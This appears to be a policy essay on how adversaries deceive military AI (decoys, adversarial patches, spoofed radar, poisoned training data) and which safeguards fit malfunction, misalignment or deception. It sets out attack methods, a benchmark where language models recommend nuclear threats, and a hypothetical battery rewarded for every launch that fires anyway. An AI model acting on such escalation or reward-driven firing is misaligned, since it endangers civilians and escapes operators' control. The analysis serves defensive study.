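This kind of deception can cause a catastrophe even if it fails. An attacker who wrongly believes that the warning software will miss the missiles launches them, and the war starts even though the software detects them. Better warning software therefore prevents such an attack only if the enemy learns that it is better.

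The ability to deceive an enemy's AI can also reduce the risk of war. Geist and Lohn's "Subversionists", the experts at their workshops who focused on tricking AI, thought it could make war either more or less likely. A state that can hide its mobile launchers from an enemy's AI does not have to fear losing them, so it has less reason to fire early. In RAND's model, covering one mobile launcher takes three large warheads on missiles with a ten-minute flight. If every launcher had three dummies that the attacker could not tell from it, the attacker would need twelve warheads for each real launcher, or 1,200 instead of 300 to destroy a hundred launchers.

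Geist developed this argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's 2025 review of the book, endorses its claim that nuclear states will take countermeasures as AI makes their forces easier to find. The hiding side knows its own launchers and submarines better than the searching side does, and can test decoys against them in simulation. Geist also proposes "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as systems that combine deepfakes, spoofed signals and radar deception.

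Deception therefore tends to make nuclear war less likely when it hides launchers, because it reassures their owner, and more likely when it hides an attack, because it tempts the attacker. Even dummy launchers used for protection carry some risk, because a rival that sees four times as many launchers leaving their garages may think an attack is coming.

### The risk as a chain of probabilities

All of these routes are chains, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the rest. The chain has four steps. An opponent attempts a deception (A), a system accepts the false appearance (D), someone uses force because of it (F), and that use of force escalates into a catastrophe (E). The chance of the whole sequence is

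P(A, D, F and E) = P(A) × P(D | A) × P(F | A, D) × P(E | A, D, F).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The formula leaves out wars that start after a failed attempt to hide an attack, because in those cases the system is not fooled. The outcome it covers is also far less severe than human extinction. A claim of extinction would need separate evidence that people could not survive or recover.

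| Step | Evidence that it can happen | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Russia and Ukraine both use decoys | Any publicly known attempt to start a nuclear war by deceiving an AI system |
| Deceived system | Printed patches fooled detectors in some trials | A confirmed case in war of a fooled military classifier |
| Use of force | A false report written with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship | An enemy behind the error, and an order that nobody cancelled |
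| Escalation | Language models often escalate in simulated crises | A real nuclear false alarm that ended in war |

Fooling a system that gives nuclear advice is probably harder than fooling one that classifies images. Geist and Lohn point out that an image classifier takes in only pixels, whereas to mislead a strategic adviser, an enemy might have to move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order. That takes more effort than printing a patch to fool an image classifier, and people can see it happening.

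Invented numbers help to compare the routes, although they are no guide to the real risk. Suppose that armies attempt 1,000 ordinary deceptions a year against systems that inform the use of force. One in 10 fools the system, 5 percent of those lead to force against the wrong target, and one in 1,000 of those strikes escalates into a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005,

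or about one every 200 years. For a deliberate attempt to start a catalytic war, suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that anyone tries, and that every later step is more likely because the instigator plans for it. The result is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00004,

or one every 25,000 years. On these numbers, the catastrophe that nobody wants is 125 times as likely as the one that somebody does, simply because ordinary deception is so common. This is the best answer to the objection about motive.

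However, the answer depends heavily on how often a mistaken strike escalates to catastrophe. If the rate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, ordinary deception would cause only one catastrophe every 200,000 years, and catalytic war would be the greater danger. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

The later steps also become more likely together. Suppose that one deceived system in 100 is deceived during a crisis. On ordinary days, a false reading leads to force 1 percent of the time, and that force leads to catastrophe 0.1 percent of the time. In a crisis the figures are 50 percent and 20 percent. The chance that a deceived system leads to catastrophe is then

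0.99 × 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.001.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the crises. Averaging each step's probability over all days and multiplying the averages would give less than a twentieth of the correct figure. If a deceiver always waited for a crisis, the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent, about a hundred times the overall average. A malfunction can also happen during a crisis, but only by chance.

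### What simulations show about escalation

Researchers have studied the escalation step mainly by asking language models what a state should do. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models prompts based on 151 scenarios, repeating each prompt five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers recommended threats.

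The advice was also unstable, with all five runs of the same question agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. This makes a model a poor adviser, but it also makes a catalytic war harder to plan, because the planner cannot predict what advice a given falsehood will produce.

One part of the experiment comes close to testing a false input. The researchers added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. An enemy who fabricated an attack would also make a state's survival seem to be in danger. But the researchers did not test the added sentences separately, so it is unclear whether the danger or the mention of a nuclear strike caused the change. A direct test would compare a model's advice when it receives both true and forged reports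 about a crisis with its advice when it receives only the true ones. No such test appears to be public.

For the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, researchers held a workshop and scenario exercises with people on how a conflict involving military AI might escalate. They concluded that escalation depends on the choice of target, the damage and the number of casualties, and that it makes little difference whether AI was involved. If so, a deceiver affects escalation mainly through what the fooled system hits. A neutral country may have a reason to fight if an interceptor falls on a town, but only a reason to complain if it falls in an empty field.

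### Human doubt and the 1983 false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide. But a confirmed warning would have left them only minutes to do so, at a time of high tension between the superpowers.

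The case is good evidence that human doubt can stop a malfunction, but weaker evidence that it can stop a deception, because the sunlight that Oko misread did not adapt to the person watching the screen. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers would doubt such a small attack would have faked several hundred missiles. But the enemy would have had to guess what would convince a particular officer, with no chance to rehearse.

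An enemy could also have chosen a moment when doubt was weaker. Suppose an officer thinks on a quiet night that the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000, and that the alarm is 1,000 times as likely to sound during an attack as at any other time. After the alarm, the chance of an attack is still only about 1 percent, so doubt is reasonable. If two armies were already fighting, and the officer therefore put the chance at 1 percent before the alarm, the same alarm would raise it to about 91 percent. An equally careful officer would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

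Machine learning could weaken this check further. Horowitz notes that adversaries or third parties might spoof warning software, and that developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large collection of real ones. Governments that trusted the software completely might employ fewer watch officers or none. Any officers who remained might defer to the software, a habit known as automation bias.

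Trust in a technology also changes over time. Horowitz describes early "hype periods", in which people think a system is better than it is, and later "trust gaps", in which it is better than they think. An enemy is more likely to succeed in faking an attack during a hype period. A trust gap helps an enemy hide a real attack, because officers may dismiss a correct warning. The forgeries that worry American officials could widen such a gap by making people doubt everything they see, which would help guard against false alarms but could waste minutes needed to respond to real missiles.

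### Other sources and the option to wait

Checking several sources is often safer than relying on one officer's doubts. In November 1979 a training program showed a massive Soviet attack on the live screens of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected anything. This false alarm resembles a deception more closely than the one in 1983, because the screens showed the kind of large, realistic attack that an enemy would want to fake. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin before officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. *AI In The Line Of Fire* mentions all three incidents.

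Extra sources help only if the enemy must deceive each of them separately. If the enemy has a one in 10 chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, the chance of fooling all three is one in 1,000. If all three send their data through the same classifier, and a single trick could defeat it, the chance may be close to one in 10.

According to Herbert Lin's review, Geist's deeper argument against relying on more data is that when some reports may be false, an analyst needs a theory about which ones to distrust and cannot get that theory from the reports themselves. If the theory is wrong, more data can make the conclusion worse. Geist adds that the computing needed to fit all the data into one picture grows too fast for computers to keep up. Lin points out that this second problem applies to the worst possible battlefield and that ordinary ones may be manageable. But a designer can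 count on ordinary battlefields only if no enemy can create a bad one deliberately.

The remaining check is political delay, which is probably the strongest one outside nuclear warning. Officials had time to examine the false report about the Chinese ship because a boarding operation takes time to prepare. Governments can telephone each other, deny a rumour or ask a neutral state what its radar detected. Even in a nuclear crisis, leaders who are sure that their forces would survive a first strike can wait to see whether the reported missiles are real. Horowitz expects states with that confidence to be the least likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

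States without that confidence have less time to decide. Some plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. Geist and Lohn think Russia is moving in this direction with its silo-based Sarmat missile, because the silos would be unlikely to survive an attack unprotected. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. So faking an attack may most easily provoke the states that have the most to fear from a hidden attack.

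According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but Israel and North Korea, have pledged in some form to keep any nuclear launch under human control. But a person who controls a launch can still act on false information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that errors in decision support systems can lead to unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control.

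The historical record is reassuring but short. Johnson adds a false report of a Soviet attack during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which makes four well-known nuclear false alarms that people stopped in time. An enemy caused none of them. If each alarm had the same chance p of leading to war, the probability of escaping all four would be (1 − p)^4, which is 5 percent when p is about 53 percent. Four escapes therefore cannot rule out even a one in two chance of war per alarm. Counting the many smaller alarms would lower the upper limit on p, but most of them never came near a decision.

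### Whether the route needs advanced AI

A machine that pursues its own goals has to be very capable to cause a catastrophe by outwitting the people in charge, but even a simple machine can cause one if an enemy deceives it. Oko used no machine learning, and as far as is known, neither did the original version of Perimeter, a Soviet system from the same decade. Accounts of Perimeter differ, but Horowitz writes that in most of them it would have responded to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would have passed the authority to launch to local commanders. If an enemy had faked signs of an attack while the telephone line was broken, those commanders would have been one decision away from nuclear war.

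Deceiving one system could lead to a catastrophe only if people rely heavily on it and have too little time to check it. The Atlantic Council finds that military AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error, although the technology creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. In an August 2026 speech reported by Eurasia Review, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, warned that AI may shorten the time for decisions and so raise the risk of escalation.

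Greater capability can both lower and raise the risk. A better system might notice that a hundred apparent bombers have left no trace on any airfield, and recommend waiting. But people rely more on systems that perform well. Geist and Lohn expected that once AI could beat people at military wargames, commanders would treat its advice as equal to or better than that of human advisers. If an AI has been right 999 times, people may not question its next answer, which could be the result of an enemy's deception.

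Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the most dangerous period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. That period ends for ordinary errors as engineers fix the faults they find, but when there is an enemy, the danger may return with every major update, because the enemy can look for faults in the new version before its owners have learned how it fails.

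## Which safeguards each diagnosis leads to

After the imaginary air-defence battery drops an interceptor on a neutral town, its owners will want to prevent a repeat. If they think the battery malfunctioned, they will test it for longer and add a second radar. If they think it was misaligned, they will retrain the software and look inside it for signs that it values launches for their own sake. If they think an enemy deceived it, they will hire people to play the enemy and buy a sensor that the enemy's transmitter cannot fool. With enough money and time they could do all of this, but in a war they have to choose what to do first, while the enemy still has the transmitter and could use it again.

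| Diagnosis | Usual safeguards | Assumption behind them | What can go wrong if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Testing, redundant parts, a fail-safe mode | Failures happen by chance and mostly one at a time | An enemy makes every part fail together, or sets off the fail-safe mode on purpose |
| Misalignment | Better training objectives, study of the model's internals, monitoring of its conduct | The fault lies in what the system pursues | A system with the right goals acts on a false picture |
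| Enemy deception | Tests by a thinking opponent, varied sensors, secrecy, fast updates, restraint in responding | Somebody chooses what the system perceives | Engineers look for an enemy and leave a faulty part or a bad reward in place |

### Adding a second radar

Redundancy means duplicating a part so that a single failure does no harm. With two radars, the army can let the software recommend a launch only when both report a missile. Say each radar reports a missile by accident on one day in 1,000. If these accidents are independent, the chance that both happen on the same day is

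0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now add an opponent who tries to fake an attack on any given day with probability 0.05 and, when trying, fools both radars with probability 0.1. The daily risk from deception is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or once in 200 days, which is 5,000 times the risk from accidents.

The probabilities are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change greatly. If the opponent tried equally often, deception would be as rare as accidental agreement only if 49,999 of every 50,000 attempts failed.

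A wrong diagnosis would also affect which sensor the army buys next. It could buy a third radar of the same type or a heat sensor, each of which gives an accidental false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both would protect equally well against accidents, reducing the daily risk of a false agreement to one in a billion. But a transmitter that has fooled two radars will probably fool a third. If it does so 95 percent of the time, the third radar reduces the daily risk from deception only from 0.005 to 0.00475. A counterfeit echo gives off no heat, so the enemy would need a second trick to fool the heat sensor as well. If that trick works one time in ten, the heat sensor reduces the risk to 0.0005, or once in 2,000 days. An army that had diagnosed a malfunction would have no reason to pay more for the heat sensor.

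Requiring sensors to agree also makes it easier to hide a real attack. If the enemy can hide a missile from either radar with probability 0.3, independently, one radar alone would miss it 30 percent of the time. When both must report the missile, the enemy only has to blind one of them, and the chance of success rises to

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

The army could let either radar trigger a launch, which would cut the chance of hiding to 0.09 but make fabrication easier. Engineers face the same choice with accidental errors, and can settle it by measuring how often each kind of error occurs. That measurement goes out of date when the errors are caused by an enemy, who can discover the rule and switch to whichever deception the rule makes easier.

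### Setting off a fail-safe mode on purpose

A fail-safe mode is a state a machine switches to when something seems wrong. Railway signals turn red when they lose power, because a stopped train is rarely in danger. Air defence has no equally safe state, because holding fire, though right when the sky is empty, is disastrous during an attack.

If the battery's fail-safe rule is to hold fire whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy can make one sensor disagree and then launch real missiles. If accidents put the battery in this mode for one hour a month, it would be holding fire during about one in 720 randomly timed raids, but an enemy who can trigger the mode can make it hold fire during every raid. In Kwik's example, where imaginary civilians stop a system from attacking a tank, the enemy exploits another fail-safe rule.

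The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or request more operator input. That is a good rule for a weapon that has lost track of its target. The directive also acknowledges the drawbacks of too much caution, stating that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. For the battery, passing the decision to another crew with its own sensors would be a better fallback than silence. An enemy could still trigger this fallback but would gain less from it.

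### Fooling an aligned system

Misalignment calls for work on the system's goals. Developers might correct the reward, study the network's internal activity to identify its goals, and monitor the system for actions that nobody wanted. They could do all three on the deceived battery and find nothing wrong. The reward favours stopping missiles and penalises needless launches. The internal activity shows that the software has identified a missile and recommends stopping it. The monitoring records a launch at a reported missile, which is the battery's intended purpose.

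Good alignment can even help the deceiver. A battery that reliably does what its operators would want when it detects a missile is predictable, and an enemy needs that predictability to plan a fake attack.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, defines steerability, reliability and robustness separately. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Reliability is performing as required under given conditions, and robustness is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A system could be steerable and reliable without being robust. Even a system that is robust in this sense may still be fooled by a good decoy, because the decoy may appear under ordinary conditions.

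Some tools for misalignment also help against particular deceptions. Studying a classifier's internals could reveal weaknesses that an adversarial patch might exploit. Monitoring a language-model agent might catch it obeying an instruction planted in a captured document, because the agent would do things its operators never asked for. Neither tool would expose a perfect counterfeit echo, because the fault is not in the network or its behavior.

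The opposite mistake is just as serious. The second hypothetical battery, whose developers had accidentally rewarded every launch, correctly identified the echoes as counterfeit and fired anyway. If investigators blamed the enemy's transmitter, the army might add a heat sensor. The sensor would show an empty sky, and the software would process that reading correctly, but the battery would still recommend firing.

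### The weak points of remedies for deception

The most direct remedy is to test a system against people who are trying to fool it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) recommend running AI systems through a range of known attacks before deployment to measure their robustness numerically. This is worth doing, but these tests cannot include tricks that an enemy invents after studying the finished system. Testers can imitate such an enemy only if they have the same access to the system and enough time to study it, and they must repeat the work after each major update.

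Secrecy can slow such an opponent down, though it is hard to keep a fielded weapon secret. Starck and colleagues describe how an enemy could study a targeting system without seeing its code, by sending out different types of vehicle and recording which ones provoke a response. The enemy would lose some vehicles but gradually learn what the system classifies as a threat. Similarly, if a battery fires at every convincing echo, the enemy can learn which echoes trigger it. Sometimes holding fire therefore limits what the enemy can learn, as well as helping to prevent mistaken attacks. But defenders can hold fire only when the echo, if real, would threaten something they can bear to lose.

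Fast updates can close a weakness after the enemy has found it. If the enemy introduces a new trick at regular intervals, and the defenders fix each one before the next arrives, the share of time for which they remain exposed is

(time to notice + time to fix) ÷ time between new tricks.

If the enemy introduces a new decoy every 30 days, and the defenders take ten days to notice it and five more to retrain and test the classifier, they are exposed half the time. Halving the time for retraining and testing reduces that share to 42 percent, but this helps only once the defenders have noticed the decoy. Halving the time to notice reduces it to 33 percent.

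Updates also give the enemy a way to corrupt the training data. In another example from Starck and colleagues, an enemy paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, knowing that the other side is photographing them to train a classifier. The classifier learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars from its own vehicles and paints them on civilian ones. An army that retrains every few days on new battlefield pictures gives the enemy many more chances to try this and leaves less time to check the pictures. Starck and colleagues suggest rules on data quality and trained staff at every stage, both of which would slow the updates.

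Secrecy and speed can make matters worse if there was no enemy. If sun glare caused the false alarm, an army that classified the incident to protect its methods might never warn other crews about the fault. Any false diagnosis wastes money and leaves a danger in place, but a false diagnosis of deception could also lead the army to accuse or attack a state that had done nothing.

### People as a fail-safe

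Many proposals rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, whatever their cause. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) defend this idea in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, citing an experiment in which researchers slightly changed pictures of school buses and a neural network labelled them as ostriches. No human operator would make that mistake, so a person who reviewed the target could prevent a disaster.

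That argument works for patches, because the competent-observer test is built on the same difference between people and machines. It fails for a good decoy, which shows the reviewer the same false picture. The chance that a deception gets past both is

P(software fooled) × P(person fooled | software fooled).

The second factor is close to 0 for a bus labelled as an ostrich and close to 1 for a perfect counterfeit missile.

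An army could easily misjudge how good its reviewers are. Suppose its software makes 100 wrong recommendations in a year. In 90 of them the image plainly shows the error, and hurried reviewers catch 95 percent of these. Good decoys cause the other 10, and the reviewers catch none of them. On average they stop 85.5 of the 100 errors, which looks impressive. If the enemy then uses only good decoys, the same reviewers will catch none of the errors these decoys cause, even though they work as carefully as before.

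When software explains its labels to a reviewer, an enemy can interfere with the explanations as well as the labels. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers subtly altered a photograph of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but according to the accompanying explanation, the label was based entirely on the cloudy sky in the background. A reviewer who trusted the explanation might reject a correct label. If an attacker could instead produce a wrong label with a sensible-looking explanation, the reviewer would have an extra reason to approve the mistake.

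Amoroso and colleagues also discuss the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. They read this as allowing machines to advise on such attacks, provided a human decides. They point out that enemies can attack the advice too, so replacing an autonomous weapon with a decision-support system changes who decides without making the information more accurate.

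A reviewer can catch a decoy only with information that did not come through the deceived sensor. With more than half a minute, the battery's officer could have telephoned another radar station. Official standards do not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The United States has said the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, so it is unclear whether the officer's approval would have met the standard.

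People often treat air defence more leniently because it is defensive and has little time to react. According to Amoroso and colleagues, people who worry about autonomous weapons generally accept systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, because it shoots at objects and reacts faster than a person could. That is reasonable when the rockets are real, but the interceptors fired at nonexistent missiles were also aimed only at objects, and one of them hit a town.

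Amoroso and colleagues favour a "glass box", in which a weapon automatically records each engagement so that inspectors can later verify that an operator was in control. In the battery's case, the recording would prove that the officer approved the launch, but not that the officer could have spotted the deception.

### Controlling the hazard whatever its cause

William Young and Nancy Leveson, who study the safety of complex systems, make a strong argument in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014) that none of these labels should determine the safeguards. Both safety engineers, who deal with accidents, and security specialists, who deal with attacks, are trying to prevent losses. Young and Leveson therefore start with the losses that matter, identify the system states that could lead to them, and design controls that keep the system out of those states.

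Their example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by making them spin at harmful speeds. The dangerous state is a centrifuge spinning too fast. Software might speed it up because of a programming error, or because an attacker has made the software register a low speed. A mechanical limiter would prevent the damage in either case, without anyone having to diagnose the cause.

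The same approach would improve the imaginary battery. The danger arises when an interceptor has no target and is falling towards people. Engineers could make interceptors destroy themselves at high altitude if their own seekers find no target, and could forbid flight paths that end over towns when others are available. These controls would have protected the neutral town whether the cause was counterfeit echoes, sun glare or a badly designed reward. In this case, they might be more useful than even the best possible diagnosis.

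Financial markets offer an example of this approach. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, uses the stock-market crash of May 2010 to illustrate how automated systems can interact in ways that nobody intends. One trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by interacting with large numbers of trading programs. He later admitted to placing orders meant to mislead other traders, although economists disagree about how much those orders mattered. American regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in trading when a share price moves too fast, whether because of an error or a trick. Congress also outlawed such deceptive orders.

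Controls that ignore the cause of a failure can limit the damage from a wrong missile launch, but they can't identify which launches are wrong. A pause works well in a market because a few minutes without trading do little harm, and a limiter works on a centrifuge because there is never a good reason to exceed the maximum speed. But operators sometimes need a missile battery to launch, and whether a launch is dangerous depends on what is in the sky. The battery's only source of that information is its sensors, which the enemy manipulates.

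Designers also need probabilities to decide how much protection to add. The second radar made accidental agreement almost impossible but still left the enemy a good chance of success. Young and Leveson's method can account for the enemy, since analysts who have identified a dangerous state then ask how it could arise, including through deliberate action. They argue mainly against starting with the causes, which is no reason to leave the enemy out of the later analysis.

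### One directive for error and enemy action

Directive 3000.09 is the best practical evidence that a single process can cover both. It is meant to reduce unintended engagements, and its definition of failure includes enemy action. The Department of Defense applies the directive's testing rules to weapons that choose their own targets and to weapons that need an operator's approval, like the imaginary battery.

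Several of the directive's requirements make most sense when an AI system faces an opponent. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. Before a weapon that requires senior approval enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The armed services must design AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. Ordinary engineering standards would have little use for this last rule, because natural hazards such as weather do not adapt to defeat a system.

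Read literally, the rule about new countermeasures applies to modified weapons, so it might not apply when the weapon stays the same and only the enemy has changed. The armed services must also monitor whether changes in the operating environment call for more testing. This partly fills the gap, but it leads to more tests, not necessarily to a new decision by senior officials.

The senior review also exempts weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator. This probably covers the battery, because the officer approves each launch. If the battery fired by itself under supervision, it might fall under a second exemption, for the local defence of staffed installations against attacks that are very large or leave little time. So the systems with the least time to detect a deception can be exempt from the review at which officials would discuss it. The deputy secretary of defense can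 also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes a measure requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. That secrecy may deny useful information to an enemy, but it also means the public can't learn whether a new enemy trick has ever led to a new review.

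### What became of the revision

The update to the directive that the White House ordered in June was due by 3 September, with annual reviews to follow, but no new version is publicly known. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), still dated the current version January 2023. Two later accounts of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons don't mention a replacement. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule for a new military command that is due to begin operating by October 2027. National Law Review reports that the same project will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

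The Pentagon may still have met its deadline, because officials could have finished a revision without publishing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine in April. But nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the requirements about adaptive adversaries and new countermeasures will remain, or whether they will cover software that only recommends targets.

Congress may write some of those requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Weapons would need a fail-safe that restores manual control and a record of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, although the administration had proposed cutting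 that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help engineers find faults of every kind, but an enemy who obtained the register would learn what fools American weapons.

Even a well-written process depends on people to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. Auditors also questioned officials from ten AI projects, some of them designed to identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether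 anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. But without monitoring, a new deception could go unnoticed for a very long time, and rapid reprogramming would not make up for the delay.

A recent rule for counter-drone weapons shows how the label given to a failure could affect which checks take place. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, since September, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". Under this wording, an official who thinks about malfunctions could conclude that a weapon with the same hardware and software has not changed, while one who thinks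 about deception could count a new type of foam decoy as a material change. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because a crew under drone attack may die waiting for a review, but this pressure makes the first reading more tempting.

### Keeping machine learning out of the enemy's reach

Militaries could avoid many of these problems by not using the vulnerable software. In 2018, Eckersley advised them to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence its input, directly or in foreseeable indirect ways, until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. Safer uses would include logistics, equipment repair and cyber defence. Eckersley also warned against leaving a human nominally in charge of choices that an algorithm's recommendations have already shaped.

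The condition for lifting this advice has not clearly been met, because attackers with full access can still fool image classifiers easily. But enemies can influence almost everything a military sensor detects, so following the advice would mean giving up nearly all AI targeting. Eckersley accepts this and acknowledges that the problem probably affects the vast majority of command and control applications. The United States and several other countries have not followed the advice, and a state that followed it alone would worry about facing faster opponents.

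Abstaining would have prevented the failure for some kinds of deception but not others. A person who examined the drone footage would recognise the patched truck, so removing the classifier would solve that problem, but only if the army had enough people to watch the footage. For the battery, engineers could replace the trained classifier with a fixed rule that any object with a certain speed and trajectory is a missile, but the counterfeit echoes would satisfy that rule too. Following Eckersley's advice removes weaknesses peculiar to machine learning, but it doesn't protect against decoys, which fooled radar operators long before machine learning existed.

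Eckersley also recommends publishing research on making AI predictable and robust, because a rival's unpredictable weapons are dangerous to everyone. States can do this and still use secrecy as a defence against deception if they share only general methods and keep their particular models, training data and firing rules secret. That secrecy gives incomplete protection, since an adversarial patch developed against a public model may also work on a secret one.

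### Agreements with other states

Rivals can agree on ways to prevent a false alarm from becoming a war. Eckersley proposes talks between militaries, and memoranda or treaties, to keep automated systems from provoking one another by accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either event could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither side has to know whether an alarm is accidental or the result of deliberate interference before it notifies the other.

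For the imaginary battery, a hotline call would have come too late to stop the launch, but it might have kept the neutral country out of the war. That country's leaders would want to know whether the launch was an attack, an accident or the result of somebody's trick. The call would help only if they believed the caller, and they are more likely to believe a state that shared its radar recordings and incident procedures with its neighbours in peacetime than one that first gets in touch after the explosion.

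Calling the deceiver is less useful, because an enemy that sent false echoes can also lie when called. Still, rivals might both gain from promising not to fake nuclear attacks, since the response to a fake could hit either of them. Such a promise would be hard to verify if a transmitter leaves no trace, and it would not bind a third party that wanted the two to fight.

### Safeguards that serve more than one diagnosis

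Some safeguards are worth buying before anyone knows what went wrong, while others help only if the diagnosis is right.

| Safeguard | Against malfunction | Against misalignment | Against enemy deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on where interceptors can fall | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Saved raw sensor data and screen records | Useful | Useful | Useful, though a perfect decoy needs other evidence |
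| Notification agreements with neighbours | Useful | Useful | Useful with third parties, less so with the deceiver |
| A reviewer with an independent source | Useful | Useful | Useful, unless the enemy fools that source too |
| A reviewer who sees only the system's output | Catches obvious errors | Catches obviously unwanted actions | Catches few good decoys |
| More sensors of the same type | Very useful | No help | Little help |
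| Sensors of different types | Useful | No help | Very useful |
| Better training objectives | Helps if the fault came from training | Very useful | No help with a good decoy |
| Tests by opponents who have studied the system | Find some hidden faults | Find some bad tendencies | Very useful |
| Secrecy about the model and firing rules | Can hide faults from those who could fix them | Can hinder outside study | Useful, until the enemy learns by probing |

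Most of the safeguards that help whatever the diagnosis take effect after the system has made an error. They limit the damage, preserve the evidence or give people a way to explain themselves. An army unsure of its diagnosis should buy these first. To make errors less likely, it has to know whether it is dealing with accidents or enemy deception, because the purchase that helps most against accidents, another radar of the same type, barely affects the enemy's chances of deceiving the system.

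The safeguards also have different drawbacks. Limiting where interceptors can fall may leave part of the capital undefended, and waiting for an independent source may let a real missile through. A commander who believes that false alarms are one-in-a-million accidents will reasonably refuse either risk, but one who believes that an enemy can cause a false alarm every 200 days might accept both.
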